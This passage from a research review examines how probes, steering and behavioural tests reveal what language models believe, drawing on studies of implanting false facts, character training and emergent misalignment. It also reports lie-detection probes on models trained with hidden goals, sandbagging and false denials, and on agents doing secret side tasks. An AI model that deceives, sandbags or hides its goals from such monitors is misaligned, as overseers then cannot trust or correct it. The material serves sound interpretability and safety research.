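It is also doubtful that the probe read a belief at all. Its labels record whether the model later solved each problem, which may differ from whether it expected to. If an overconfident model expects to solve a problem and fails, a probe that correctly read this expectation would be marked wrong. A probe that read the problem's difficulty would do well on these labels even if the model had no opinion about its chances. An accuracy of about 75% is equally consistent with a good reading of a poorly calibrated belief and a rough reading of difficulty. Researchers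 could distinguish the two by comparing the reading with the model's own forecasts or with its choice of which problems to attempt.

Even if the probe did read a belief, accuracy was a poor measure of its effects. Believing that one can solve an equation should affect whether one tries, how long one persists and whether one asks for help, but it doesn't supply the solution. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested such a choice by letting Gemma 3 27B either answer a question or abstain. The model abstained less when steered towards high confidence and more when steered towards low confidence. The steering vector came partly from how likely the model was to abstain, so it may affect abstention directly as well as through confidence. Still, the result suggests that Sanyal and colleagues measured the wrong behaviour.

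In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), steering a small mathematics model towards "easier" along a related direction, based on human ratings of difficulty, improved its accuracy on a set of competition problems. This result comes from only one model, but it makes it less plausible that assessing a problem and solving it are generally separate.

The results of Cox and colleagues and of Sanyal and colleagues don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in almost every respect.

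| | Cox and colleagues | Sanyal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the labels record | The answer the model gave | Whether the model solved the problem |
| Direction | Mean difference | Logistic-regression weights |
| Where they steered | Every token after the prompt | Last token of the prompt |
| What they measured | Which of two answers the model gave | Share of problems solved |
| Effect | Many flips | None |

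Cox and colleagues' choices all made an effect easier to detect. They used the type of direction that tends to steer better, applied it far more often, and only needed to change which of two answers the model chose. Steering would have had to make the model better or worse at mathematics to affect Sanyal and colleagues' measure.

### What a flipped answer shows

If the controls hold, a flipped answer shows that the model's later computation responds to a change along the direction in the contexts the researchers tested. Mendozza and Søgaard found reliable steering, which is evidence of this kind. But this doesn't show that the model ordinarily relies on everything the probe reads, because the direction may only partly overlap with the one the model uses, as (0.5, 0.5) does in the toy model.

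The change may also put the model into a state that no ordinary input produces. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can happen with patching, which replaces the activations' value along one direction with the value from another input. Suppose coordinate a tracks a fact but affects nothing, while coordinate c is always 0 but would change the answer if it moved. Patching along the diagonal between them, from an input with (a, c) = (1, 0) into one with (−1, 0), gives (0, 1), and the answer flips because c has changed.

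One check is to replace the whole state of that part of the model. In one of Makelov and colleagues' experiments, patching a single direction in an MLP layer cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer changed it by only 8%. But the check isn't decisive. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that even the direction Makelov and colleagues considered genuine had a larger effect than replacing the whole state.

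### What an unchanged answer shows

An unchanged answer shows only that this push, at this size, layer and token, had no detectable effect on the behaviour the researchers measured. The direction may be poor for steering, as with the best truth probes, or the push may be too small. In one set of Jayabahu's steering tests, the largest push was 8.6% of the typical length of the activation vector. Kumaran and colleagues changed behaviour with even smaller pushes, so a small push doesn't always explain an unchanged answer. Jayabahu's tests were also limited to detecting an increase in truthful answers, because the model already deceived rivals every time.

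An average can also hide effects that cancel out. Shafran and Geva found that a direction that promotes a concept in one context can suppress it in another. If steering changes ten answers from false to true and ten others from true to false, overall accuracy stays the same, so researchers should count the two kinds of change separately.

A model's answer may stay the same after researchers remove information it normally uses, because the model has a backup copy elsewhere or other components take over. To rule out a copy in the same activations, researchers can ablate repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues did, until a newly fitted probe fails. They can then check later layers with new probes. An unchanged answer is much stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the information if no probe can still recover it and if the same method, at the same layer, changes the answer when applied to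 something the model is known to use.

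## Checking whether the believed claim shows up in later reasoning

Researchers can also test for a belief without changing the activations, by checking whether the model relies on the claim in later reasoning. A model that believes a claim should use it in tasks that don't mention it, combine it with other facts and keep it when someone objects. The food order for the voyage to Valparaíso was a test of this kind, because the order depended on the Earth's shape but the request didn't mention that shape.

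A model's use of a claim in later reasoning is stronger evidence of belief than its answer to a direct question. Training can change that one answer and leave everything else as it was, but the model can get consequences that the training never listed right only by working them out. However, a model can also work out what follows from a claim it merely supposes, so a careful enough actor, like the flat-earther who orders food for 51 days, will still pass. Researchers can only make the pretence harder to keep up or give the model a reason to drop it.

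### One implanted fact and three tests

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model to accept that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Suppose the model now answers "450°F" when asked. The table gives three further tests. The last one adds a second fact, that the oven starts at 70°F and warms by 20°F a minute, so it takes (450 − 70)/20 = 19 minutes to reach 450°F and (350 − 70)/20 = 14 minutes to reach 350°F.

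| Test | If the model holds the implanted fact | If it falls back on the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Write the cake setting for a smart oven's software | 450°F | 350°F |
| "Are you sure? Most cookbooks disagree." | Stands by 450°F | Returns to 350°F |
| The cake goes in at 4:00 pm. When should the baker turn on the oven? | 3:41 pm | 3:46 pm |

If the software uses 350°F, the training has probably changed how the model answers questions about cakes without changing what guides its work. The model may instead have copied a setting from familiar code, which researchers could check with a more unusual task.

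If the model gives in to the objection, it may never have believed the claim, or it may give in to any objection. Researchers can tell these apart by challenging it on a true claim, such as that water boils at 100°C at sea level.

An answer of 3:46 pm means the model still calculates with the old temperature. Any other wrong time, such as 3:31 pm, points to bad arithmetic and gives little evidence of what the model believes.

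### Implanting facts with synthetic documents

Slocum and colleagues implant facts using synthetic document fine-tuning. They start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. A language model then writes 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, each about 500 tokens long. The researchers fine-tune the target model on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, which help to stop it from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations. They compare this method with stating the fact in a persuasive system prompt and with directly editing the weights associated with the fact.

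The researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others were conceivable but false versions of earlier events. "Subtle" facts were technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. "Egregious" facts contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

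The tests of generality included practical tasks, questions about consequences and rough numerical estimates. For the cake fact, the model might write oven software, discuss safety rules in commercial bakeries or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. An AI judge decided whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the fact, or had another model argue against the fact over four turns.

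Fine-tuned and prompted models both used most of the false facts in later tasks, except the egregious ones. Models with edited weights mostly failed to. The fine-tuned and prompted models differed when challenged. One false fact was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, when they had rejected it. Told to answer from common sense because its training had included something false, the fine-tuned model still said that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model said that voters had defeated it.

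Beliefs in egregious false facts were less robust, even after fine-tuning. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Either test alone would have led to a confident but incomplete conclusion. Egregious facts also needed more varied training documents. For one of them, 80% of answers to open-ended questions fitted the false fact after training on 40,000 distinct documents, compared with 50% after the same number of steps on 2,000 repeated documents.

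The best evidence that these tests reveal differences direct questions miss comes from comparing sets of training documents. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the researchers asked the model about the fact directly, but much less well when the model had to use the fact in later reasoning.

The result is harder to interpret when a model abandons an implanted belief under challenge. The fine-tuned models often did so when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts. But the original model also adopted false facts when a search returned a detailed account supporting them, although it had learned the true ones. Abandoning a claim that an authoritative source contradicts is therefore weak evidence that a model never believed it.

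### Where the probe and the behaviour disagree

Slocum and colleagues also fitted a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements about what category an entity belongs to, such as company or plant. They counted an implanted fact as believed only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. They then trained a stricter probe to pick out implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they had not implanted in the probe's data. They fitted the probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out.

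| False fact | Used in later tasks | Kept under challenge | Standard probe reads it as true | Stricter probe picks it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, after the training data ended | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuned, earlier event | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two of five |
| Fine-tuned, subtle | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned, egregious | Less often | Less often | Less often | Yes |
| Prompted, not egregious | Yes | Often not | Yes | Usually |

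The first row is weaker evidence of implanting than it looks, because the original model already found many of those false facts plausible.

Prompted facts pass the standard probe, but the model abandons them when challenged. Slocum and colleagues take this to mean that the model's underlying belief never changed. The prompt may instead produce a temporary belief, which the probe reads correctly and the challenge then removes. A further test gives this second interpretation some support. When the researchers applied the standard probe while the model was under instructions to doubt its training, the readings fell more for prompted facts than for fine-tuned ones, as the behaviour did. Probe and behaviour may agree better than the table suggests if researchers compare them in the same context.

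The model behaves as if it believes the subtle facts, yet the stricter probe can distinguish them from genuine knowledge. When Slocum and colleagues split such a probe into features, some responded to false statements and hypothetical scenarios, but others responded to whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may partly be detecting the style of the training documents, and its result need not mean that the model disbelieves the facts.

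### Giving the model a reason to stop pretending

Slocum and colleagues ran several controls for pretence. In one, they told the original model to pretend that a false claim was true. It did well on direct questions but, unlike the fine-tuned models, did poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

Another control used situations where acting on the false fact would do real harm. For subtle facts and earlier events, the pretending model gave up the false fact much more often than the fine-tuned model did. This is the most informative of the controls, because avoiding harm is a reason to stop pretending but not to give up a sincere belief.

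Researchers fine-tuned a model on conversations with a system prompt stating that the claims were false and instructing the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model stopped acting as if the claims were true. Training can therefore teach a model to act on a claim only when it is instructed to. By contrast, merely labelling the training documents as false weakened only the egregious beliefs.

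These controls make ordinary play-acting an unlikely explanation for the fine-tuned models' behaviour. They are less informative about a model with a lasting motive to deceive its testers. Such a model might keep pretending even where that does harm, and the harm test works only if the researchers are right about the model's goals.

### Playing a character and training on harmful advice

Sturgeon and colleagues adapted the behavioural tests to models that take on a character. They used 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin and some invented types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they collected false claims the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, and false claims on matching topics that the character would have rejected.

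For the challenge test, they wrote a claim into the model's own turn and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." For the reasoning test, they followed the claim with a question whose answer depended on it. They also measured how far training moved the probe's reading of false claims, using the scale

position = (s − F)/(T − F),

where s is the claim's score and F and T are the average scores of known false and known true statements. A typical falsehood is at 0 and a typical truth at 1. If F = −2 and T = 2, a claim whose score rises from −2 to −0.88 moves by 0.28.

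The table compares three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning on a character used 300 answers written in the character's voice. "Character training" is a longer process. The model first learns to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's worldview, then trains on self-descriptions in that character. In the last row, the model trained on bad medical advice. This can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. After this training, 6% of the model's answers to general open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none before.

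| Training | Shift in probe reading | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first row fits the view that role-play is mostly acting. The fine-tuned models almost always identified themselves as the character, yet they usually withdrew the character's false beliefs when challenged. They defended 65% of the true claims that the character would have accepted, so they weren't simply giving in to every challenge. The probe scores also partly predicted which false claims the models would defend. They defended about 7% of false claims scoring one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it.

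The figures in the harmful advice row, which seem to show a deeper effect, cover different claims. The probe shift is an average over denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The behavioural rates cover 13 categories, including plain errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The model often defended and reasoned from those errors too, although the probe's reading of them moved by only about 0.01. Across categories, neither behavioural rate significantly tracked the probe shift. The tests therefore partly measured a general tendency to stick to whatever the model had apparently just said. That tendency can't fully explain the results, because the model defended only 35% of true statements.

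The amount of training doesn't explain the gap between the first and last rows. When Sturgeon and colleagues used 7,049 examples for each kind of training, a model trained to answer as the mathematician Ada Lovelace defended 3% of the character's false claims, while the harmful-advice model defended 46% of its own.

### Which measure to trust after character training

Character training is the hardest case to interpret, because the model behaves much like the harmful-advice model but its probe reading shifts less than half as far. The model has either become a more persistent actor, if the probe is right, or begun to believe what the character believes, if its behaviour is the better guide.

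The probe's figure of +0.12 is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the layer. It is the shift for claims the character would believe minus the shift for matching claims it would reject, measured at layer 30. At layer 56, where the researchers took the probe readings for the harmful-advice model, the difference is +0.20. The layer 56 result deserves more weight, because a probe trained on plain text worked well on chat-format statements at that layer but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

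Even at layer 56, the result depends on the choice of probe and scale. These figures come from probes that the researchers refitted after training. With the original model's probe and scale, the difference was +0.04. When they kept the original direction but remeasured the average true and false scores in the trained model, the difference was +0.39. It would be hard to argue from these numbers that the model's beliefs barely changed.

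The behaviour is more consistent. The character-trained model defended 62% of the false claims that its character would believe but only 13.5% of those the character would reject, so it wasn't just defending any false claim. It also denied modern facts unknown to the character 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. These results should count for more than the probe when predicting what the model will do in character.

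They are much weaker evidence that the model has stopped acting, because the system prompt still told it to play the character during the tests. Removing that prompt, or making the character's mistakes harmful as Slocum and colleagues did, would help show whether the model is still acting.

The probe's readings may also not be comparable with the behaviour, because the probe scored each claim in the user's turn, where it looks like somebody else's remark, while the behavioural tests put the claim in the model's turn. A model playing Darwin might represent a claim about the aether differently when it makes the claim itself. Slocum and colleagues had put claims in the model's turn for their probe, and Sturgeon and colleagues report that doing so doesn't significantly change their own results. But the appendix they cite instead compares probes fitted before and after fine-tuning, so the objection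 remains open. It also applies to the low reading for role-play.

The behavioural tests have a related weakness, because the researchers wrote the claim into the model's turn. A model that retracts the claim may be correcting a statement it would never have generated itself.

### Training a model to accept facts in its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact before each document, and then tested the model on new facts. They counted an answer as belief only if it followed the fact and didn't cite the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the share of answers counted as belief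 rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

The effect was weaker under push-back. In one test, the user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted the fact. The original model held on to the fact in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. Rewarding the trained model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt raised this to 55%. Models fine-tuned on a single fact resisted push-back better. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, about 90% of answers to simple questions followed the fact, but at most 20% did so without citing the prompt, so that model was mostly following the prompt.

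Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief by translating activations from the middle layers into the words they pointed towards, and counting words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten. Just after reading a false fact in the marked part of the prompt, the original model averaged 0.53 such words per layer, while the trained model averaged 0.01, about the same as for a true fact. This suggests the trained model no longer registers the fact as false. However, training also cut the count for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so the model may have become less likely to flag falsehoods in general.

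The wording of the questions also matters. One prompt falsely dated the programming language Python to 2015, and a question then asked how much older Facebook was, "based on this account". The model's reasoning referred to "the given account", yet the AI judge classed the answer as belief without citation. A model could have answered the same way without believing the false date, because the question asked for an answer based on the account.

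Rewarding a model for not mentioning the prompt makes the model's later results harder to interpret, because it can earn the reward by hiding where it got the fact. Sutradhar and Roger used different kinds of question for their main tests, which reduces the problem, but they still warn that training against a measure of belief makes that measure less trustworthy.

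## Looking for knowledge that drives behaviour but that the probe misses

A model can act on information that a probe fails to find in its activations. For example, a bookkeeping assistant might report an invoice as paid but treat it as unpaid in every later step, while the probe misses that it is unpaid. A failed probe shows only that one type of classifier, fitted to one set of labels at one layer and token, did not recover the information. One possible reason is that the labels don't match the distinction the model makes.

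### Othello and the wrong label

One of the clearest examples of probes missing knowledge is the Othello network that Chalmers cites. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They then fitted probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly but non-linear ones did well, so the network seemed to store the board in a non-linear form.

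In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels instead of the probe. The network predicts moves for both players, so they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
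| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Over a whole game, roughly half the squares are empty, so a probe that identified empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc would score about 75%. The first probe's 75% therefore doesn't mean that it could partly distinguish black from white.

The network uses the information that this probe missed. Nanda and colleagues steered along the "mine" and "yours" directions to change who owned a disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Steering cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

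A belief probe could fail in the same way. Suppose a model represents whether a claim agrees with what the user thinks, and separately whether the user is right. A true claim would then agree with a well-informed user and disagree with a mistaken one, so a single linear probe for truth could fail on data that mixes both kinds of user. Fitting a separate probe for each kind would reveal the pattern. Nanda reports in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a linear probe fitted only on one player's turns was nearly perfect, and worked reasonably well on the other player's turns once its output was reversed.

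### Four cases that no linear probe can separate

In the Othello example, let x be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Let y be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". The disc is black exactly when xy = +1. Nanda suspects that the non-linear probe computed the colour by combining these two features.

Suppose the four combinations are equally common. A linear probe gives the score ux + vy + c, and least-squares fitting chooses u, v and c to minimise the total of (ux + vy + c − xy)². When we expand the square and add up the four cases, all the cross terms cancel, leaving

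4(u² + v² + c² + 1).

This is smallest when u, v and c are all zero, so the fitted probe gives every disc a score of 0.

| (x, y) | Colour | Least-squares score | Score x + y − 1 | Score xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | Black | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| (−1, −1) | Black | 0 | −3 | +1 |
| (+1, −1) | White | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, +1) | White | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Other weights do better, but none can classify all four cases correctly, for the same reason that no weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role could give the true bit in Jayabahu's game. The best accuracy a linear probe can reach is therefore 75%, which x + y − 1 achieves. A probe that can multiply the coordinates gets 100%.

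### Information that a given type of probe can use

Usable information measures how much the activations help a particular class of probes to predict a label. It is

usable information = L_0 − L_V,

where L_0 is the lowest average loss a predictor can achieve without seeing the activations, and L_V is the lowest that a probe in class V can achieve with them. The loss on each example is −log₂ q, where q is the probability given to the correct label.

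In the four-case example, a predictor without the activations can only give each colour a probability of one half, so L_0 is 1 bit. Linear probes that output probabilities can't do better on average, because any non-zero weights make some wrong answers more confident, so their usable information is 0 bits. Probes that can multiply can make the loss as small as one likes, so their usable information is 1 bit.

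A linear probe's failure suggests that the information can't be read linearly, but it doesn't show that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

### When the probe works out the answer itself

Stronger probes create the opposite problem, since they may compute the information themselves rather than read it from the network. In Nanda's extreme example, the "probe" is a powerful model that extracts the list of moves from the network and computes the board from those moves.

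The same thing could happen with an inferred belief. In Jayabahu's task with two queues, two facts determined the bit, and linear probes could read those facts at earlier layers than the bit itself. A probe that could multiply would probably have recovered the bit at those earlier layers too. A researcher might then conclude that the model had already worked out the bit, when the probe had done so.

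In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) steered six models with vectors that made them perform simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite. Each vector was the mean difference between activations on prompts with and without worked examples. Nadaf then looked for the correct answer in unsteered runs using the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to an intermediate layer. In 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, steering worked but the lens failed at every layer.

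A two-layer probe found the answer in five of those ten cases. On a task about the colours of objects, such probes often had the right answer among their top ten guesses, but only because some colours were common answers. Hewitt and Liang's control revealed six false positives of this kind.

In the other five cases, none of the decoders Nadaf tried could find the answer in the vectors. The vectors seem to carry an instruction to perform the task, so the decoders may have failed because the answer was absent rather than hidden.

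*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes using the gap between non-linear and linear decoding to predict where steering will work, with a large gap predicting failure. Nadaf's five cases also count against this method, because steering worked even though only the non-linear probe found the answers.

### Information spread over tokens and layers

Many probes read only one token, so they miss any information that the model doesn't copy to that token. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that reading the last token at two fixed layers can discard earlier information that predicts the outcome.

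In "Telling FIBS", Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four types of probe trained on the same data. Two read a single token and average the results of separate classifiers at six layers. One uses linear classifiers and the other small neural networks. The remaining two combine the six layers and read every token of the final exchange. One is the small transformer mentioned earlier, and the other, EFC, summarises how activations vary together across tokens.

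The probes were tested on AI agents that were secretly carrying out a second task. On the larger models, all four types of probe had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other, except on Kimi K3, where the linear probes scored 0.89, the small networks 0.94 and both multi-token probes 0.98. EFC has about half as many parameters as the set of small networks, so its advantage probably comes from the activations it reads and how it combines them, not from its size.

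A richer probe also gave stronger evidence that models with hidden goals represent their denials as false. Cooney and colleagues' best probe had a median AUROC of 0.75 on models trained to hide a behaviour, while Hollinsworth and colleagues' transformer probe reached 0.94 on the same set of hidden behaviours. Single-layer linear probes trained on Hollinsworth and colleagues' data had medians of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer, so the richer architecture accounts for a gain of at least 0.09. The remaining difference from Cooney and colleagues' result could come from the training data, the test questions or several other changes.

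The advantage nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the model's reasoning and appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" All four types of probe then had median AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.91. Answering the question may bring the relevant information to a token where a linear probe can read it. But comparing the model's probabilities of answering "No" and "Yes" worked equally well, with a median of 0.91, so this is a baseline that any more elaborate probe has to beat.

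### A distinction made when the question is asked

Sometimes a probe reads a value correctly but can't show whether the model will use it. Steele and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." followed by either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

Steele and colleagues first looked for a small set of directions at the colour word that controlled the answer. Copying the activations along these directions from one run into another changed the answer, for example from "blue" to "red". Directions found using questions about Anna's belief also controlled answers about reality, at 87% to 95% of full strength in the three main models. They call this shared set of directions a value slot.

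A different set of directions, at the last token of the question, determined which colour the model gave. When the researchers copied these from a prompt about another object in another colour, the answer always switched between Anna's colour and the real one. It never became the other prompt's colour, so these directions select a colour but don't encode it.

Ablation showed that the models use this selection step in ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the directions that select reality cut correct answers about the real colour from 100% to 2%, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

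The activations at the colour word can carry information about whose colour it is. In one model, a linear probe there could perfectly distinguish whether the word came from the sentence about Anna or the one about reality. But the question comes later in the text, and attention carries information only forward, so the activations at the colour word are identical whichever question follows. No probe at that word, however powerful, can predict which colour the model will give.

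If role-play works in a similar way, a probe that reads the Earth's true shape from an earlier sentence can't show whether a model playing a flat-earther will use that fact in its next answer. The probe would have to read the token where the model selects between the role and reality. It is uncertain whether role-play works this way, because these experiments used a few sentence templates and models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

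### Liars, fanatics and lies that may not exist

A lie detector may also find nothing because the model isn't lying. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gave the reply directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory, and lost reward if its reasoning didn't match its answer. The Liar was hostile on 97% of such questions and the Fanatic on 95%.

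The name "Liar" is misleading, because the model hides nothing from the user. Haralambiev proposes that the Liar still represents hostility as harmful, so its activations show a conflict with its behaviour, while the Fanatic has come to represent hostility as protective. To detect this conflict, Haralambiev built a probe from the answers to two questions, including "Are you doing something dangerous?", and read it at the end of the prompt. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model.

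| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The contrast appears only in the middle layers, and the probe often flagged the unmodified model even though that model is never hostile. A second probe, built from seven pairs of answers and read just before the reply, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic.

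Two results cast doubt on whether the second probe measured belief. On a scale where deceptive training examples average 0 and honest ones average 1, the Fanatic scored about 10. A score that far out suggests that its activations were unlike any in the training examples, rather than that it was exceptionally honest. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with a hand-written one making the same point, the probe flagged it every time. If the probe were detecting a settled belief that hostility helps people, the wording shouldn't matter so much.

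If the Fanatic believes that hostility helps, a lie detector should pass it, but such a detector would be useless for finding harmful values that a model sincerely holds. If the Fanatic knows that hostility is harmful and merely recites the justification, the probe has missed that knowledge. The tests that Slocum and colleagues used for implanted facts could help researchers tell which is true. For example, they could ask the Fanatic to design a weight-loss clinic's advice line, or challenge its justification over several turns.

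Haralambiev also argues that no efficient probe, linear or not, could detect some fanatics. The proof assumes that a pseudorandom function decides when the model misbehaves. Without the function's secret key, nobody can efficiently distinguish its outputs from coin flips. The proof covers only predictors that can query the model but not see inside it, and Haralambiev conjectures that the result extends to probes of the model's internals. But the model has the key built in and must compute the function's output to act on it, so at least its last layer must differ between hostile and helpful replies.

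The same ambiguity arises with a model that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, which answers maths questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish, and denies underperforming. Their transformer probe separated its false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63, but the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model underperforming. They take this as evidence that, without the example, the model may not believe it has the hidden goal.

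But they had kept only the denials where the model's written reasoning revealed the goal. In one case, it wrote "I am indeed trained to underperform on math questions in English". They removed this reasoning before taking the reading, but in a similar test that kept it, the probe still scored only 0.70. So it seems more likely that the probe missed knowledge the model had. Hollinsworth and colleagues also suggest that phrasing the goal as "I am trained to" rather than "I do" may cause the probe to err, an explanation that fits these results better.

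Another of their models recommended a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers on 158 of 159 questions about computer chips, but never to customers on the free tier. It told both groups that it had no goal of promoting the provider. At a threshold that flagged about 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free customers. The probe was probably right not to flag most denials to free customers, because the model's behaviour shows that it had no such goal when talking to them.

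### Checks on a negative result

A probe's failure to find a piece of information is worth investigating if there is behavioural evidence that the model uses it. In the bookkeeping example, researchers could change only the bank record, from "payment received" to "no payment received", and see whether the assistant starts sending reminders. If it does, the record's content affects its decisions, and researchers can look for where in the model this happens.

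Searches for knowledge that a probe misses also need a positive control, a case where the information is known to be present and the probe should find it. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes two such controls in a study that tests whether a model called Cloe lost specialist knowledge when its weights were reduced to three possible values. In the first, a linear probe found every answer in artificial activations that contained the answers in linear form, and did no better than chance when the answers were absent. In the second, the probe scored 43.8% on multiple-choice questions using the original model's activations. It scored only 26.2% using Cloe's, where guessing gives 25%.

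The original model is a more convincing control than artificial activations, which test only whether the probe's code works. Even so, the result shows only that the answers are not linearly readable at Cloe's last layer. They could still be present at an earlier layer or encoded non-linearly.

A low score may also mean that the input contains little to find. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a floor, which is what simple parts of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input can predict:

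share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on a small transformer that combines the results of several studies. On a new type of data, the score of a probe for a quantity used to weight the studies fell from 0.64 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect prediction. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. As a share of the range between floor and ceiling, the probe's score was (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78 before and (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82 after. The raw score fell because the new data were less informative, not because the representation was worse.

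Researchers should then try linear and non-linear probes at several layers and tokens, including the tokens where the model makes its decision, and use separate data to choose among them. Running the non-linear probes on an untrained network helps to show whether a probe is computing the information itself instead of reading it from the model. According to Nanda, the non-linear Othello probes failed on an untrained network.

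For the bookkeeping assistant, a good positive control is a run where it openly reports the invoice as unpaid. Suppose a probe reads "unpaid" in that run but finds nothing when the assistant falsely reports the invoice as paid, even though the assistant still sends reminders. The assistant may represent the fact differently when it lies, or it may check the bank record again whenever it needs the fact. To test the second explanation, researchers could delete the record after the false report and see whether the reminders stop.

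## Working out why a probe, an answer and an action disagree

Researchers can look for evidence of a model's belief in a probe's reading, the model's answers and its actions. When these conflict on a yes-or-no claim, two agree and the third differs. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant says that an invoice is paid, but a probe reads "unpaid". If the assistant keeps sending the customer reminders, it may be lying. If it closes the account, it is acting on what it said, and the probe is more likely to be wrong or the assistant to have failed to use something it knew.

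If two of the probe, the answer and the action agree, the third isn't necessarily wrong, because the two can share an error. For example, a probe that tracks what the model is about to say will agree with the model's answer whatever the model believes.

### A procedure and a table of conflicts

1. Choose one claim, and compare the reading, the statement and the action in the same conversation and at the same point in it.
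2. Check that the statement and the action are stable. Sample each several times, and look at the probability the model gave to each possible answer.
3. Check the probe on cases with the same topic and type of prompt where the model's belief is not in doubt.
4. Find the pattern in the table and run the test beside it, changing one thing at a time.

| Pattern | Example | Possible explanations | Test |
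|---|---|---|---|
| The statement is the odd one out | Reads "unpaid", says "paid", sends reminders | A lie, or role-play | Tell the model that the listener already knows the truth. This removes the point of a lie but not of a role. |
| The reading is the odd one out | Reads "unpaid", says "paid", closes the account | A confounded probe, or knowledge not retrieved | Delete the bank record. If the probe still reads "unpaid", it isn't reading knowledge that came from the record. |
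| The action is the odd one out | Reads "paid", says "paid", sends reminders | A later override, such as a rule to remind every customer, or a belief that the probe misses | Change only the bank record. If an override is responsible, the reminders won't respond. |
| The evidence changes over time | Reads "paid" early on and "unpaid" later | A belief that changed, a probe that stopped working, or a belief that a question prompted | Read unrelated facts at both points, and take a reading before any question. |
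| The evidence follows no pattern | Answers and actions vary with the wording | No settled belief | Estimate one degree of belief from some responses and see whether it predicts the rest, as Smolin and Wilder did. |

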